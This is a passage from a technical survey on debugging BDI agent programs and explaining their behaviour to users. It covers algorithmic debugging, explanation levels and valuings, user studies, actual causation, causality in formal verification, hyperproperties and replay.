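*An algorithmic debugging approach for BDI agents* (Ahlbrecht, 2022) adapted the technique to Jason, and *An algorithmic debugging approach for belief-desire-intention agents* (Ahlbrecht, 2023) expanded the work. The tree consists of the plans the agent adopted, with the plan for each subgoal below the plan that posted that subgoal. Algorithmic debuggers usually rerun a program to build the tree, but Ahlbrecht builds it from a log of changes to the agent's state.

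A plan, unlike a function, does not return a value that the programmer can check. The debugger instead asks whether it was right to adopt the plan's goal in that situation and whether the agent achieved the goal. A "no" to the first question locates the fault immediately. To help the programmer answer the second, the debugger shows the agent's beliefs and intentions when the plan finished. The goal's name often indicates what should be true by then.

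Ahlbrecht's example is a version of Blocks World in which the agent sometimes has to package a block before delivering it. The relevant plans are:

```
+!completeTask(Id,Colour)
      <- !prepared; !holding(Colour); !processed; !delivered.
+!processed : packaging
      <- goto(packing); putDown; activate.
+!delivered
      <- goto(dropzone); putDown.
```

The environment reports a failed delivery, although the agent program shows no error. The programmer starts the debugger on the goal of completing the task. All the goals were right to adopt, so only the answers about achievement matter:

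```
completeTask(t0,red)       not achieved
 |- prepared               achieved
 |     (4 goals below)     not checked
 |- holding(red)           achieved
 |     (3 goals below)     not checked
 |- processed              not achieved
 |- delivered              not checked
```

The programmer judges `processed` a failure because the block is packaged but the agent no longer holds it. This goal has no subgoals, so the fault should be in its plan. The agent puts the block down to package it and never picks it up again. The programmer has checked four of the twelve goals, and the debugger has skipped the seven goals below `prepared` and `holding(red)`.

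The 2023 version continues the search inside the goal it has found by checking whether the relevant plans have the right context conditions, whether one of those conditions should have held but did not, whether the plans are in the right order and whether a plan is missing. If the agent chose the right plan, the programmer checks that plan's steps one by one. In the example, the programmer would find nothing wrong with moving, putting down the block or packaging it. The debugger can then only suggest that the steps are in the wrong order or that one is missing, which is the case here.

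The result also depends on what the programmer takes `processed` to mean. Someone who thinks it means only that the block is packaged would answer that the agent achieved it. The debugger would then move on to `delivered`, which failed and has no subgoals, and report the delivery plan instead. Both readings are defensible, and adding a pick-up step to either plan could repair the program.

### How many questions

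Much of the research on algorithmic debugging has tried to reduce the number of questions, which depends heavily on which result the debugger asks about next. Ahlbrecht's example works from the top of the tree downwards. Single stepping works from the bottom up, so it may ask about many small, correct results before it reaches the fault. Shapiro's divide-and-query instead picks a result with about half of the remaining tree below it. The debugger discards that half if the result is right and the rest if it is wrong. If every question halved the remaining tree, about ten questions would be enough for a tree of 1,000 results. This is impossible when a result has hundreds of direct parts, because each answer may remove only one of them.

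In tests on benchmark programs, *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)* (2011) ranks three variants of divide-and-query best and single stepping worst, with top-down search near the bottom. None of the benchmarks were agent programs. Ahlbrecht has a prototype and a worked example, but has not measured how many questions the debugger saves or whether it helps programmers.

The benefit may be smaller for agent programs. Ahlbrecht notes that agents often post the same goal again until they achieve it, which turns the tree into a chain, and that the debugger then offers little advantage over stepping through the run. In Winikoff's Blocks World run, for example, the eleven `deliver` goals are nested one inside another. If the programmer treats the useless attempt to pick up a second block as a failure of every goal that contains it, a top-down search needs ten questions to reach the goal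 where the attempt happened. Divide-and-query needs four, so it would recover some of the advantage.

However, the programmer might not start the debugger in this case, because the agent delivered all three blocks. Ahlbrecht acknowledges that an agent can misbehave and still achieve its goal, and recommends "why?" questions for such faults. The debugger also cannot ask about a goal that the agent should have adopted but did not, since that goal is not in the tree. When one intention undoes what another has achieved, the debugger can find the goal that failed as a result, but the programmer has to decide which intention is at fault.

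Divide-and-query asks fewer questions, but they are not necessarily easier to answer, because it jumps around the run. Chronological order is usually easier to follow. Caballero and colleagues report that algorithmic debugging has not yet moved from universities into industry. MacLarty, Somogyi and Brown, in *Divide-and-query and subterm dependency tracking in the Mercury declarative debugger*, cite difficult questions as one reason algorithmic debugging is not widely used. Some debuggers accept "don't know" as an answer. In a thesis on the Mercury debugger, MacLarty lets programmers mark which part of a result is wrong, so that the search can jump to the code that computed it. A programmer debugging the packaging agent could similarly mark the agent's missing belief that it was holding the block, and a tool could go directly to the step that removed that belief.

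### What each method needs from a person

Dennis and Oren's dialogue needs a person who can predict the run in detail, including the plans, their priorities and the agent's beliefs at particular times. These predictions can be wrong, because the dialogue is meant to find where they are wrong. If the agent takes part, Dennis and Oren treat its trace as correct and any disagreement as the human's mistake. Algorithmic debugging needs less detail but relies on correct answers. The programmer only has to judge whether the agent achieved a goal, not predict which plan it will choose, and the program is checked against this judgement.

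A wrong answer can therefore mislead the debugger without warning. If the programmer accepts a wrong result, the debugger discards the part of the tree that may contain the fault. The root is still marked as wrong, so the search continues and eventually reports a step in the remaining part as faulty, even if the code there is correct. This risk remains when software answers the questions. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* replaces the programmer with a language model to debug programs that solve abstract puzzles, so the search depends on how accurately the model predicts what each step should produce.

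Neither method can find a mistake that the person and the program share. In Winikoff's Blocks World example, a programmer who predicted the run from the faulty program as written would also expect the agent to try to pick up a second block, so there would be no disagreement to discuss. The dialogue could expose the fault only if the programmer reasoned from the plan they had meant to write. The agent would then reply that this plan was not in its library.

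The mistake can also be about the world. The rover's plan adds the belief `at_waypoint` when it performs `move1`, without checking where the rover is. If the wheels slipped and no percept corrected the belief, the rover's trace and the human's would both show it at the waypoint. A programmer using Ahlbrecht's method would see the same belief and might well answer that the rover had achieved its goal.

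## Turning a trace into an explanation for users

A programmer can follow an answer made up of plan names, context conditions and step numbers, but most users of an agent have never seen its program. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a household robot that refuses to bring its owner another beer because of a daily limit. The paper's account for developers has twelve entries, including the start of a reasoning cycle, the full text of a plan, the creation of intention 59 and the completion of two internal actions, but the owner only needs to know about the limit. A tool for users therefore has to leave out most of the trace and put the rest into words they would use.

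### Three levels of detail

Yan and colleagues propose three levels of explanation, each with its own vocabulary:

| Level | Intended readers | How it describes the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developers | The interpreter selected a plan, created intention 59 and sent the owner a message |
| Design | Designers and software architects | No plan was applicable for the goal of the owner having a beer, so the robot handled the failure with its plan `too_much_beer` |
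| Domain | End users and domain experts | The robot established that the daily limit ruled out the request |

At each level, the log becomes a narrative, a list of events written as sentences. The user picks an event and asks about it, and the answer consists of the earlier events in the same narrative that have a causal link to it. Formally, level *i* has three parts:

```
L_i = ⟨ E_i, b_i, ρ_i ⟩
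```

E_i is the set of events that can appear at level i. The function b_i maps each event to the lower-level events it summarizes, and ρ_i maps each event to the events at the same level that explain it. If one design-level event explains another, the implementation-level events behind the first must explain those behind the second. A simplified account can therefore leave out causes, but it cannot introduce a causal link that the detailed account lacks. Whoever designs a level decides what counts as a causal link there.

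The prototype, which works with Jason, covers only the implementation and design levels. The domain level, meant for ordinary users, needs knowledge that the program does not contain, such as a description of how the robot should handle requests. Yan and colleagues left it for later, so it exists only as an example. The design level is a poor substitute. If the owner asks why the robot told them `too_much(beer)`, the design-level answer is that the robot had to manage a failure using the plan `too_much_beer`. The only hint of the limit on beer is the plan's name, and the programmer could have chosen a different name.

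A summary for users can also hide a fault. In the program that Yan and colleagues print, the limit is ten beers, but the robot refuses only if the number already drunk is greater than ten, so it would still bring an eleventh. An owner reading their domain-level events would see that the robot had validated the daily limit before the eleventh beer. To notice the mistake, someone would need the count and the comparison, which the domain level leaves out.

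### The "Why did you do that?" button

Koeman and colleagues had already built a prototype for end users in 2019, for robots programmed in Gwendolen. By default, its explanations stop at the reason the interpreter selected a plan or created an intention, but users can click on parts of the text for more detail. For example, a user who asks why the robot lifted some rubble can click on the belief that it was at position (5,5) to find out where that belief came from. The explanations first state that the interpreter selected a plan containing the action, and then give the reasons for selecting it. Winikoff's debugging answers leave the first part implicit, but Koeman and colleagues thought users should see it.

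The rewording relies on a predicate dictionary, in which a programmer writes a phrase for each predicate in the application. For example, `state(X)` becomes "the robot is in state X". The tool translates the programming language's own symbols, so `+!` becomes "added the goal". In the program for the oil-rig aircraft, `enactRoute(route2, t2)` becomes "enact route2 with target t2", but the operator still needs to know which route `route2` is.

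A dictionary changes the words in a trace but not the concepts behind them. One reworded entry describes an intention to "respond to the event start which has no plan yet", which would mean little to someone who did not know how Gwendolen works. A wrong dictionary phrase for a predicate would also turn an accurate trace into a false explanation.

### Beliefs, desires and valuings

Rewording cannot supply a reason that is missing from the trace. When two plans were applicable, a user may want to know why the agent chose one over the other, and the order of the plans in the program is rarely a satisfying answer. The psychologist Bertram Malle distinguishes three kinds of reasons people give for their actions: desires, beliefs and valuings. A valuing expresses a positive or negative attitude towards an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues,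 2021) added valuings to explanations of BDI agents, in the form of preferences between options.

Their example is the coffee tree that Winikoff later used for contrastive explanations. Here the agent is Jo, an academic visiting another university, and each of the three options has ratings:

| Option | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen machine | Bad | None |
| Ann's office | Good | None |
| Coffee shop | Very good | High |

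Each option also has a distance, which depends on where Jo starts. Jo cares most about quality, then cost, then distance. The designer has to supply these ratings and priorities.

The method explains an action by going through the choices that led to it. For each choice, it gives the condition of the option Jo took, the conditions that ruled out other options, and his preference for it over any other available option. For example, if Ann is out and Jo goes to the shop, the explanation is that he had money, Ann was not in her office, and he preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. If Ann is in, the explanation no longer mentions her, and the preference covers both alternatives.

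The method then adds the goals that the action served and any links to later actions. For example, it explains that Jo paid in order to get coffee at the shop. It also includes failed attempts. If Jo sets out for Ann's office to get coffee from her machine, but Ann leaves for a meeting before he arrives, the explanation of why he went to the shop includes that failed attempt.

A second algorithm turns these factors into English and explains each preference by comparing the options. If quality matters most, the explanation is that Jo chose the shop because its coffee is the best. In another version of the example, where quality and price matter equally and Jo starts near the shop, the explanation is that the shop is better on quality and distance than the other options. This is true, but it leaves out price, even though price matters as much as quality and the shop is the only option that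 costs money. The algorithm can mention drawbacks in other cases. For example, it can explain that Jo chose the kitchen's poorer coffee because it was cheaper and closer.

### Adding times to the factors

Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpeaX*, extend this method to AgentSpeak programs and attach a time to every factor. Suppose someone asks why the agent did step *x* at time *t*. The agent did it while carrying out plan P, which it had adopted at an earlier or equal time *s*. Five rules determine the explanation:

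| What the trace shows | What the explanation gains |
|---|---|
| The agent adopted P for goal G, and x was in P or in a plan for one of its subgoals | The desire for G, at time s |
| x had a precondition, and it held | The belief in any part of it that earlier steps had not already ensured, at time t |
| The context condition of P held | The belief in that condition, at time s |
| Plan Q had the same trigger, but its context condition did not hold | The belief that Q's condition was false, at time s |
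| Another plan was also applicable, but the agent preferred P | The preference for P over that plan, at time s |

The second rule keeps explanations from repeating what earlier steps achieved. In Blocks World, for example, `pickUp` requires the agent to be at a block and not to be holding one. The preceding `gotoBlock` ensures that the agent is at a block, so the explanation includes only that it is not holding one.

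Jason takes the first applicable plan, so the explainer adapts the last two rules. It mentions a rejected plan only if that plan comes before the chosen one in the program, and it adds a preference only if the trace records preferences separately. Otherwise, it could present the order of the plans as the agent's preference. Winikoff and colleagues claim that the method handles failure, but unlike the coffee method, the five rules never add a plan that the agent tried without success.

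Their case study is a robot that checks a series of locations for garbage. Two plans handle the goal of checking them, listed here with their labels and with dots for a series of subgoals:

```
checkslot_rec     +!check(slots) : not garbage(r1)
                     <- next(slot); !check(slots)
checkslot_base    +!check(slots) : garbage(r1)
                     <- ...
```

The condition `garbage(r1)` means that there is garbage where the robot is. The first plan moves the robot to the next location and posts the same goal again, so the plan can call itself. The second plan leads through its subgoals to the action `pick(garb)`. Winikoff and colleagues print an excerpt from the explainer's answer to why the robot did this at time 2:

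| Output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ccond garbage(r1)@2` | At time 2, the robot believed there was garbage at its location, as `checkslot_base` requires |
| `ccond not(garbage(r1))@1` | At time 1, it did not believe this, as `checkslot_rec` requires |
| `desire carry_to@2` | It had a subgoal of carrying the garbage to the disposal point |
| `desire checkslot_base@2` | It was checking locations, using the plan for when there is garbage |
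| `desire checkslot_rec@1` | It had been checking locations since time 1, using the plan for when there is none |
| `desire ensure_pick_rec@2` | It had a subgoal of making sure that it picked up the garbage |
| `desire take@2` | It had a subgoal of taking the garbage |
| `ncond not(garbage(r1))@2` | `checkslot_rec` was not applicable at time 2, because its condition was false |

The times show that the robot found nothing at the first location, moved on, posted the same goal again and then found garbage. Without them, the first two lines would contradict each other, because `checkslot_rec` would be both a plan the robot followed and one it could not use. A goal-plan tree drawn from the program could not show this sequence, because `check(slots)` contains itself and the tree would never end. AgentSpeaX instead uses plan instances, each recording a plan the agent adopted at a particular time.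 The times also distinguish this action from the robot's later garbage pickups.

The output is still far from an explanation for users. The first and last lines of the excerpt express the same fact, and two of the "desires" are labels for different plans for the same goal. Someone watching the robot would probably be satisfied with the first line alone. Winikoff and colleagues leave the presentation to other software. In their design, a question arrives as an AskWhy message and the factors go back in a TellWhy message, so another agent could also ask for an explanation.

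The case study used a Jason run that had been translated by hand into the form the explainer reads. The paper argues that this does not affect whether the explainer computes the right answer, and that the existing logger already records the necessary information, but the program to extract it from the log did not yet exist. A person doing the translation can resolve ambiguities without noticing them, such as which plan instance an action belongs to. The explainer also assumes that each step appears in at most one plan instance, so someone has to give repeated steps different names. The case study shows that the rules produce a sensible answer from a suitable trace, but it does not test the whole process from a Jason run to an explanation.

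### What people prefer

Harbers, Broekens and colleagues (2010), in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, describe three studies of characters in virtual training. Participants chose or rated explanations of the characters' actions, and the most common alternatives were the goal directly above the action and the belief that made the action appropriate:

| Participants | Task | Result |
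|---|---|---|
| 8 navy instructors | Fighting a fire on a ship | Mostly chose goals |
| 20 people new to the task | Fighting a fire in a house | Chose beliefs for most kinds of action |
| 30 people familiar with the task | Making pancakes | Rated goals at 2.9 to 3.2 out of 5 and beliefs at 2.4 to 2.8 |

Harbers and colleagues suggest that beginners can often infer a character's goal but not what it believed, and that experts may overlook this. They also consider that the instructors may have known better what helps trainees. Some of the difference between the groups comes from the actions in each study. The beginners' preference for beliefs was strongest for actions that depended on a choice or a condition (85 and 97 per cent), and the instructors saw no such actions. The two groups were closer on steps in a fixed sequence, where both most often chose the goal directly above the action (51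 per cent of the instructors' answers and 43 per cent of the beginners'). Kopecka, Such and Luck also regard users' characteristics as important for choosing an explanation, but note that it is hard to tell which matter most.

People kept their own explanations short. Of the 88 explanations the instructors wrote, 62 had one element and 26 had two. In the pancake study, participants selected an average of 1.7 elements from the character's goals and beliefs. However, when they rated explanations with a single element, no type scored higher than 3.4 for any kind of action, which is slightly above the middle of the scale. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues conclude in their slides on this study, *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, that every action seemed to need at least one element besides its goal. Only ten people rated each type of explanation.

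Two later surveys added valuings. In the first, which *Why Bad Coffee?* summarizes, 109 people recruited online ranked five explanations of a choice of coffee. They preferred explanations that gave a specific comparison, such as better coffee than the kitchen's at a lower price than the shop's, or that combined a valuing with beliefs. Both did better than beliefs alone or a goal with beliefs (p < 0.05). A vague valuing, that this was the best coffee available, usually came last. The exception was the group in which Jo had gone to the shop, a choice that the statement fitted well.

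Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, used a phone assistant called SAM. It buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. The full explanation had four kinds of elements:

- **Beliefs:** there was no bicycle, and there was money for the bus.
- **Valuing:** the bus was faster than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.
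- **Link:** SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus.
- **Desire:** SAM wanted to allow the user to catch the bus.

Participants ranked five combinations of these elements and preferred the valuing with the beliefs. The full explanation and the valuing alone shared second place, ahead of the beliefs alone and the beliefs with the desire. According to a statistical model of the rankings, the odds that people would prefer an explanation were about 11 times as high when it included a valuing. Beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and desires by 1.7, while links reduced them by 69 per cent. Links appeared only in the full explanation, so people may have disliked its length rather than the links. Winikoff and Sidorenko do not recommend dropping links on this evidence.

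They also conclude that explanations with a single factor are too short. The main evidence is that people preferred the valuing with beliefs to the valuing alone. The beliefs-only explanation apparently contained two beliefs, so it does not test the claim well. The valuing alone also ranked as high as the full explanation, which suggests that content matters more than length. It may have appealed to people partly because it contained a lot of information, including a comparison of travel times and SAM's assumption about the user.

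Participants rated their trust in SAM only once, so the survey cannot show which explanation increased it. Among 74 people, trust in SAM correlated moderately (0.46) with trust in technology generally.

### Preference, faithfulness and prediction

A faithful explanation states what actually produced the behaviour, whether or not it sounds plausible. The surveys did not ask people to judge faithfulness, and participants who read about SAM had no program to check. Suppose SAM's program takes the bus plan only because it comes first, without comparing travel times. The explanation about the faster journey would then be false, but participants would have had the same reasons to prefer it. A faithful explanation would have to leave out the valuing, as AgentSpeaX does for a Jason agent with no recorded preferences, and people would probably like it less. Choosing explanations by their ratings could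 therefore reward a designer for adding preferences that did not affect the decision.

A faithful explanation may still be a poor guide to what the agent will do next. None of these studies tested whether participants could predict the agent's behaviour. Harbers and colleagues had instructors judge what would help trainees understand, but did not measure whether trainees learned more. The spatula and charging scenarios in Winikoff's 2026 survey suggest that people do not necessarily judge an agent better when given the explanation they prefer.

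SAM's explanation also does not let users predict whether SAM will buy another ticket tomorrow if there is a bicycle, which someone who normally cycles would want to know. The valuing compares the bus only with walking, because no bicycle was available. Even the preferred explanation is not enough for this prediction, because it gives no travel time for cycling. Researchers could test such predictions by giving people an explanation, describing a new situation and asking what the agent will do.

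## What a single trace can show about causes

Predicting what SAM will do when there is a bicycle requires knowing what it would have done had its beliefs been different. A trace lacks this information because it records only one run. It does give the order of events, so it can rule out as a cause any belief that the agent acquired after it acted. But showing that an earlier belief caused an action also requires a model of what else could have happened.

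### Two programs with the same log

As an illustration, consider two programs for an agent that is about to leave the house:

```
weather   +!go_out : raining       <- take(umbrella); leave
          +!go_out : not raining   <- leave

habit     +!go_out : true          <- take(umbrella); leave
```

Suppose it is raining and both agents believe this. Their logs of beliefs and actions are identical, each containing the belief `raining` followed by `take(umbrella)` and `leave`. Yet only the *weather* agent took the umbrella because of the rain. On a dry day, it would leave the umbrella at home, while the *habit* agent would still take it.

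Recording the applicable plans as Winikoff does would not distinguish the two programs. His set Δ contains the bodies of the applicable plans but not their context conditions, and in the rain both agents have one applicable plan with the same body. The programs can be told apart by their plan libraries, because only one contains `raining`. A log of the kind Ex-Plan reads would also distinguish them, but only because it includes the text of each plan.

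### Two plans with the same step

The plan library does not settle every case so easily. Suppose that another agent has two plans for going out:

```
rain       +!go_out : raining          <- take(umbrella); walk
forecast   +!go_out : forecast(rain)   <- take(umbrella); catch_bus
```

The agent believes that it is raining and that the forecast is for rain, so the plans *rain* and *forecast* are both applicable. The interpreter selects *rain* because it comes first, and the agent takes the umbrella. A tool that uses Winikoff's formula would attribute this to the agent's goal of going out and its belief that it was raining. But if the agent had not believed it was raining, the interpreter would have selected *forecast*, and the agent would still have taken the umbrella.

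This seems to conflict with Winikoff's own principle, which requires an explanation to be a choice point where a different choice would not have led to the step. Whether it does depends on whether "the step" means this particular occurrence of `take(umbrella)`, as part of the *rain* plan, or any taking of the umbrella during the run. Without the belief, that particular occurrence would not have existed, but the agent would still have taken the umbrella.

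Winikoff's step numbers do not determine which step of one run corresponds to a given step of another. If the posted goal is step 1, taking the umbrella is step 2 whichever plan the interpreter selects.

The formula gives a good answer to a programmer who wants to know how the run reached a line of code, which is a question about the occurrence. A user is more likely to be asking about the kind of action, and might conclude from the same answer that the agent would leave the umbrella behind if the rain stopped. A tool could guard against this by removing the cited belief from the recorded belief base, selecting a plan again and checking whether the new plan also contains the step. This takes little computation when the step is in the plan itself, but if the step lies several subgoals further down, the tool has to simulate the run up to that point.

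### Actual causation

Philosophers call the cause of a particular event an "actual cause", to distinguish it from the causes in general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Under the simplest test, which lawyers call the "but for" test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the test's main weakness with a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the test because the bottle would have shattered without it, yet most people would call her throw the cause.

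Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that handles such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. It describes a situation by variables and by equations that determine each variable from the others, apart from those that outside circumstances fix. To test a cause, one replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and recalculates the rest. Setting the variables X to the values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

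```
AC1   X = x and φ are both true in the actual situation.
AC2   Some other values x' for X would make φ false, possibly while
      a set of variables W is held at its actual values w:
          [X ← x', W ← w] ¬φ
AC3   No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.
```

Unlike the but-for test, AC2 allows some variables to be held at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If one holds that fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw does not save the bottle, whichever actual values one holds fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

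The agent with two umbrella plans has the same structure. Ignoring the possibility that a plan fails, its equations are:

```
rain_plan      =  raining
forecast_plan  =  forecast  and  not rain_plan
umbrella       =  rain_plan  or  forecast_plan
```

The *forecast* plan did not execute in the actual run. If we hold this fixed and make `raining` false, neither plan executes and the agent leaves the umbrella behind. The belief that it was raining is therefore an actual cause, as Winikoff's answer implies. The belief about the forecast is not an actual cause, because the *rain* plan executes with or without it.

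This result depends on including the plans as variables. A simpler model has only the two beliefs and the action, with the equation `umbrella = raining or forecast`. Halpern analyses a model of this form for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started. Applied to the umbrella, his results are:

| Variables in the model | Causes under the 2001 and 2005 definitions | Causes under the 2015 definition |
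|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and action | Each belief separately | The two beliefs together |
| Beliefs, plans and action | `raining` only | `raining` only |

Halpern argues that including variables for the mechanism suggests we care how the outcome came about. Choosing between the two rows is therefore close to choosing whether to ask about the occurrence or about the kind of action.

Whether an event counts as a cause can also depend on which alternatives seem normal. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. If the model has a single variable for the track, flipping the switch did not cause the arrival. If it has separate variables for "went left" and "went right", the flip counts as a cause, because one can hold "did not go left" fixed while setting the switch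 to the left, and then the train doesn't arrive. Halpern rules this out by requiring the alternative to be at least as normal as what actually happened, and a train that fails to follow the switch is less normal.

The same objection could be made to the umbrella result, which relies on a situation where *forecast* is the only applicable plan but does not run. The rules of the language forbid this. A similar objection seems to apply to Suzy's throw, since it is not normal for an accurately thrown rock to miss an intact bottle either, but Halpern counts her throw as a cause.

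Halpern says he knows no convincing way to show that any definition of actual causation is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but refers to dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account. It develops twelve definitions of its own, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest. A debugging tool that claims to report "the cause" should therefore state which definition and which variables it uses.

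### Causes in verification

Researchers in formal verification have adapted these ideas to traces. They often start from a model checker, a program that searches the possible runs of a system for one that violates a specification. If it finds one, it returns the trace as a counterexample, and an engineer then has to work out what went wrong.

*Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) addresses the first step of this work, finding where the trace contradicts the specification. It treats each signal at each moment as a true-or-false variable. A value is a cause if changing it would stop the specification from failing, possibly after changes to other values. For example, suppose three signals should always be true and all three are false at the start. Correcting any one of them stops the failure only once the other two are correct, so all three are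 causes. IBM's verification tool RuleBase PE marks the causes of the first failure with red dots.

The method can be applied to the Blocks World run with the specification that the agent never tries to pick up a block while holding one. This specification first fails at step 17, where two dots would mark the attempt to pick up b2 and the belief that the agent was holding b3, because changing either value removes the violation. The dots explain why the specification is false on this trace, but not why the program produced the trace. The method also never checks whether the program could have produced the corrected version. Beer and colleagues report that the dots considerably speed up users' work, but give no measurements.

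When a system with several components fails, people often want to know which component is to blame. Gössler and Le Métayer (2013), in *A General Trace-Based Framework of Logical Causality*, ask what would have happened if a given component had behaved correctly. Suppose one robot reports a block's position late, another drops the block, and the delivery fails. Both robots violated their specifications. If the delivery would have failed even with a punctual report, but would have succeeded if the second robot had held on to the block, only the drop contributed to the failure.

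The alternative run is hard to work out. *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems* (Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu) notes that the analyst of such a system has only the observed trace and the components' specifications. A specification usually permits many behaviours, so it may not determine what a correct component would have done next. *A Hybrid Approach to Causality Analysis* (Wang, Geoffroy and colleagues, 2015) derives the alternative behaviour without rerunning the whole system, and finds that emulating individual components, where possible, makes the analysis more precise than relying on their specifications.

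In *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues study systems that respond to their surroundings indefinitely. They define causes as patterns in the inputs, such as a signal arriving at some odd-numbered step, and effects as patterns in the outputs. One example is an arbiter, which grants two users access to a shared resource in turn. A good arbiter grants access only on request, whereas a wasteful one alternates between the users whether or not they ask. To test whether one user's requests caused the grants, they remove those requests from the trace, keep the other user's requests unchanged and calculate what the arbiter would do. The wasteful arbiter still grants access, so the requests were not the cause. It resembles the *habit* agent, which takes its umbrella in any weather.

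They also consider a good arbiter that receives two requests and gives one grant, in response to the first. Without the first request, the second would have led to a later grant. They handle this as Halpern's definition does, by letting parts of the alternative run revert to what actually happened, so that the second request still has no effect. But they point out that this is unnecessary if one describes the effect more precisely, as a grant at that particular moment. The but-for test would also have been enough for the umbrella if the question had been about the particular occurrence.

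Alternative runs should differ from the actual one as little as possible, but with infinite runs there may be no closest alternative. Suppose the proposed cause is that requests keep arriving forever. In an alternative run they must stop at some point, but stopping one step later always gives a run closer to the original. Coenen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only runs that violate the proposed cause in the same way and at the same points.

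The methods need different information and different amounts of computation. Several involve NP-complete problems, for which every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

| Method | Needed besides the trace | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern's 2015 definition | Equations linking the variables | NP-complete for a single value, and harder for combinations |
| Beer and colleagues | The violated specification | NP-complete for the exact causes; an approximation takes time proportional to the length of the trace and of the specification |
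| Gössler and Le Métayer | Specifications of the components and of the whole system | Depends on how one constructs the alternative runs |
| Coenen and colleagues | A complete model of the system and a proposed cause | Always computable, using a model with one copy of the system for each position in the trace |

The approximation in RuleBase PE runs fast enough that users do not notice it, though in one example it marks a value that the exact definition excludes. The last method reveals the most about the system but also requires the most input, because someone has to supply both the model and a guess at the cause. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for a guess by giving an algorithm that computes the cause directly. Earlier algorithms could only check one candidate or try candidates one by one.

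Identifying a cause from a single trace still requires a model of the system. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) defines a cause relative to a system, a trace and a "similarity relation", which determines which alternative runs count as closest to the real one. The trace does not determine this relation, so someone has to choose it.

### Questions that need several traces

Some questions cannot be answered from one trace, however detailed. Suppose an agent has access to its owner's four-digit PIN and displays messages on a public screen. The owner wants to be sure the messages do not depend on the PIN. In the recorded run, the PIN was 4821 and the screen showed "ready". A program that always displays "ready" and one that displays it only when the PIN is odd would both produce this trace.

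Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain what makes this requirement different. An ordinary trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. "The agent never tries to pick up a block while holding one" is such a property, so a monitor can check each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set of trace properties, which means that it judges the system's whole collection of runs at once. For a program that makes no random choices, the requirement about the PIN is:

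```
for all traces t1 and t2 of the program:
    if   public_inputs(t1) = public_inputs(t2)
    then messages(t1) = messages(t2)
```

If there is only one trace, t1 and t2 are the same and the condition holds automatically. Two traces can prove the program insecure if their public inputs match but their messages differ. Proving it secure by observation would take 10,000 runs for each sequence of public inputs, one for every PIN. The alternative is to prove security from the program itself. Standard temporal logics can refer to only one run at a time, so *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced logics that can compare several. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) also includes other requirements that compare runs, such as those about what an agent knows and about robustness.

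Coenen and colleagues prove that causation belongs in this group too. They use two machines that can both produce a run in which a light is off at first, then comes on and stays on. The first machine has no inputs and can only produce this run. The second has a button that keeps the light off forever if someone presses it at the start. Not pressing the button is therefore a cause of the light coming on in the second machine, but not in the first, which has no button.

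Suppose a trace property held for exactly those machines in which this was the cause. Every trace of the machine with the button would satisfy it. The other machine's only trace is one of these, so that machine would satisfy the property too, which contradicts the assumption. This result is stronger than the umbrella example, which shows only that one log can fit two programs. Even someone who could examine every possible run of a system could not identify the cause by testing each run separately. They would have to compare the runs.

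### Replaying a run with a change

A developer can produce the missing runs by replay, which means running the program again from a recorded state, with or without a change. For the two agents with the same log, a developer could restore the state just before each agent adopted the goal of going out, replace the belief that it is raining with the belief that it is dry, and let the agent continue. The *weather* agent would leave without its umbrella, and the *habit* agent would still take it. This works even if the developer cannot read the agents' plans.

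Making a single change applies only the but-for test. For the agent with two umbrella plans, deleting the belief `raining` would not stop it taking the umbrella. To apply Halpern's definition, the developer would also have to prevent the *forecast* plan from running, which means changing the program or the interpreter as well as the beliefs. Trying every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, since keeping or removing each of 20 beliefs gives more than a million combinations.

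Developers can also change the program and replay the run. In the Blocks World example, they could repair either the context condition of *fetch* or the order of the plans. A replay with either repair would confirm that the changed part made a difference, but not that it was the fault.

One condition for an informative replay is that the developer can restore the agent's full state. A debugger may need only the beliefs and goals to display a past moment, but the interpreter also needs the unfinished intentions, the pending events and the state of any random number generator to continue from it. Without the generator's state, the two runs may differ by chance, and the developer has to repeat both versions many times, as with the three-agent programs that Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker tested.

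The environment must also respond to the change. The perceptions saved by a record-replay tool are valid only while the agent acts as it did in the recorded run. If it now leaves without an umbrella, the recording cannot show whether it gets wet. A simulator can calculate the new perceptions, as Winikoff's specification of each action's effects does for Blocks World. For a robot in a real building, nobody can return the building and the people in it to their earlier state, so the result is only as reliable as the simulation.

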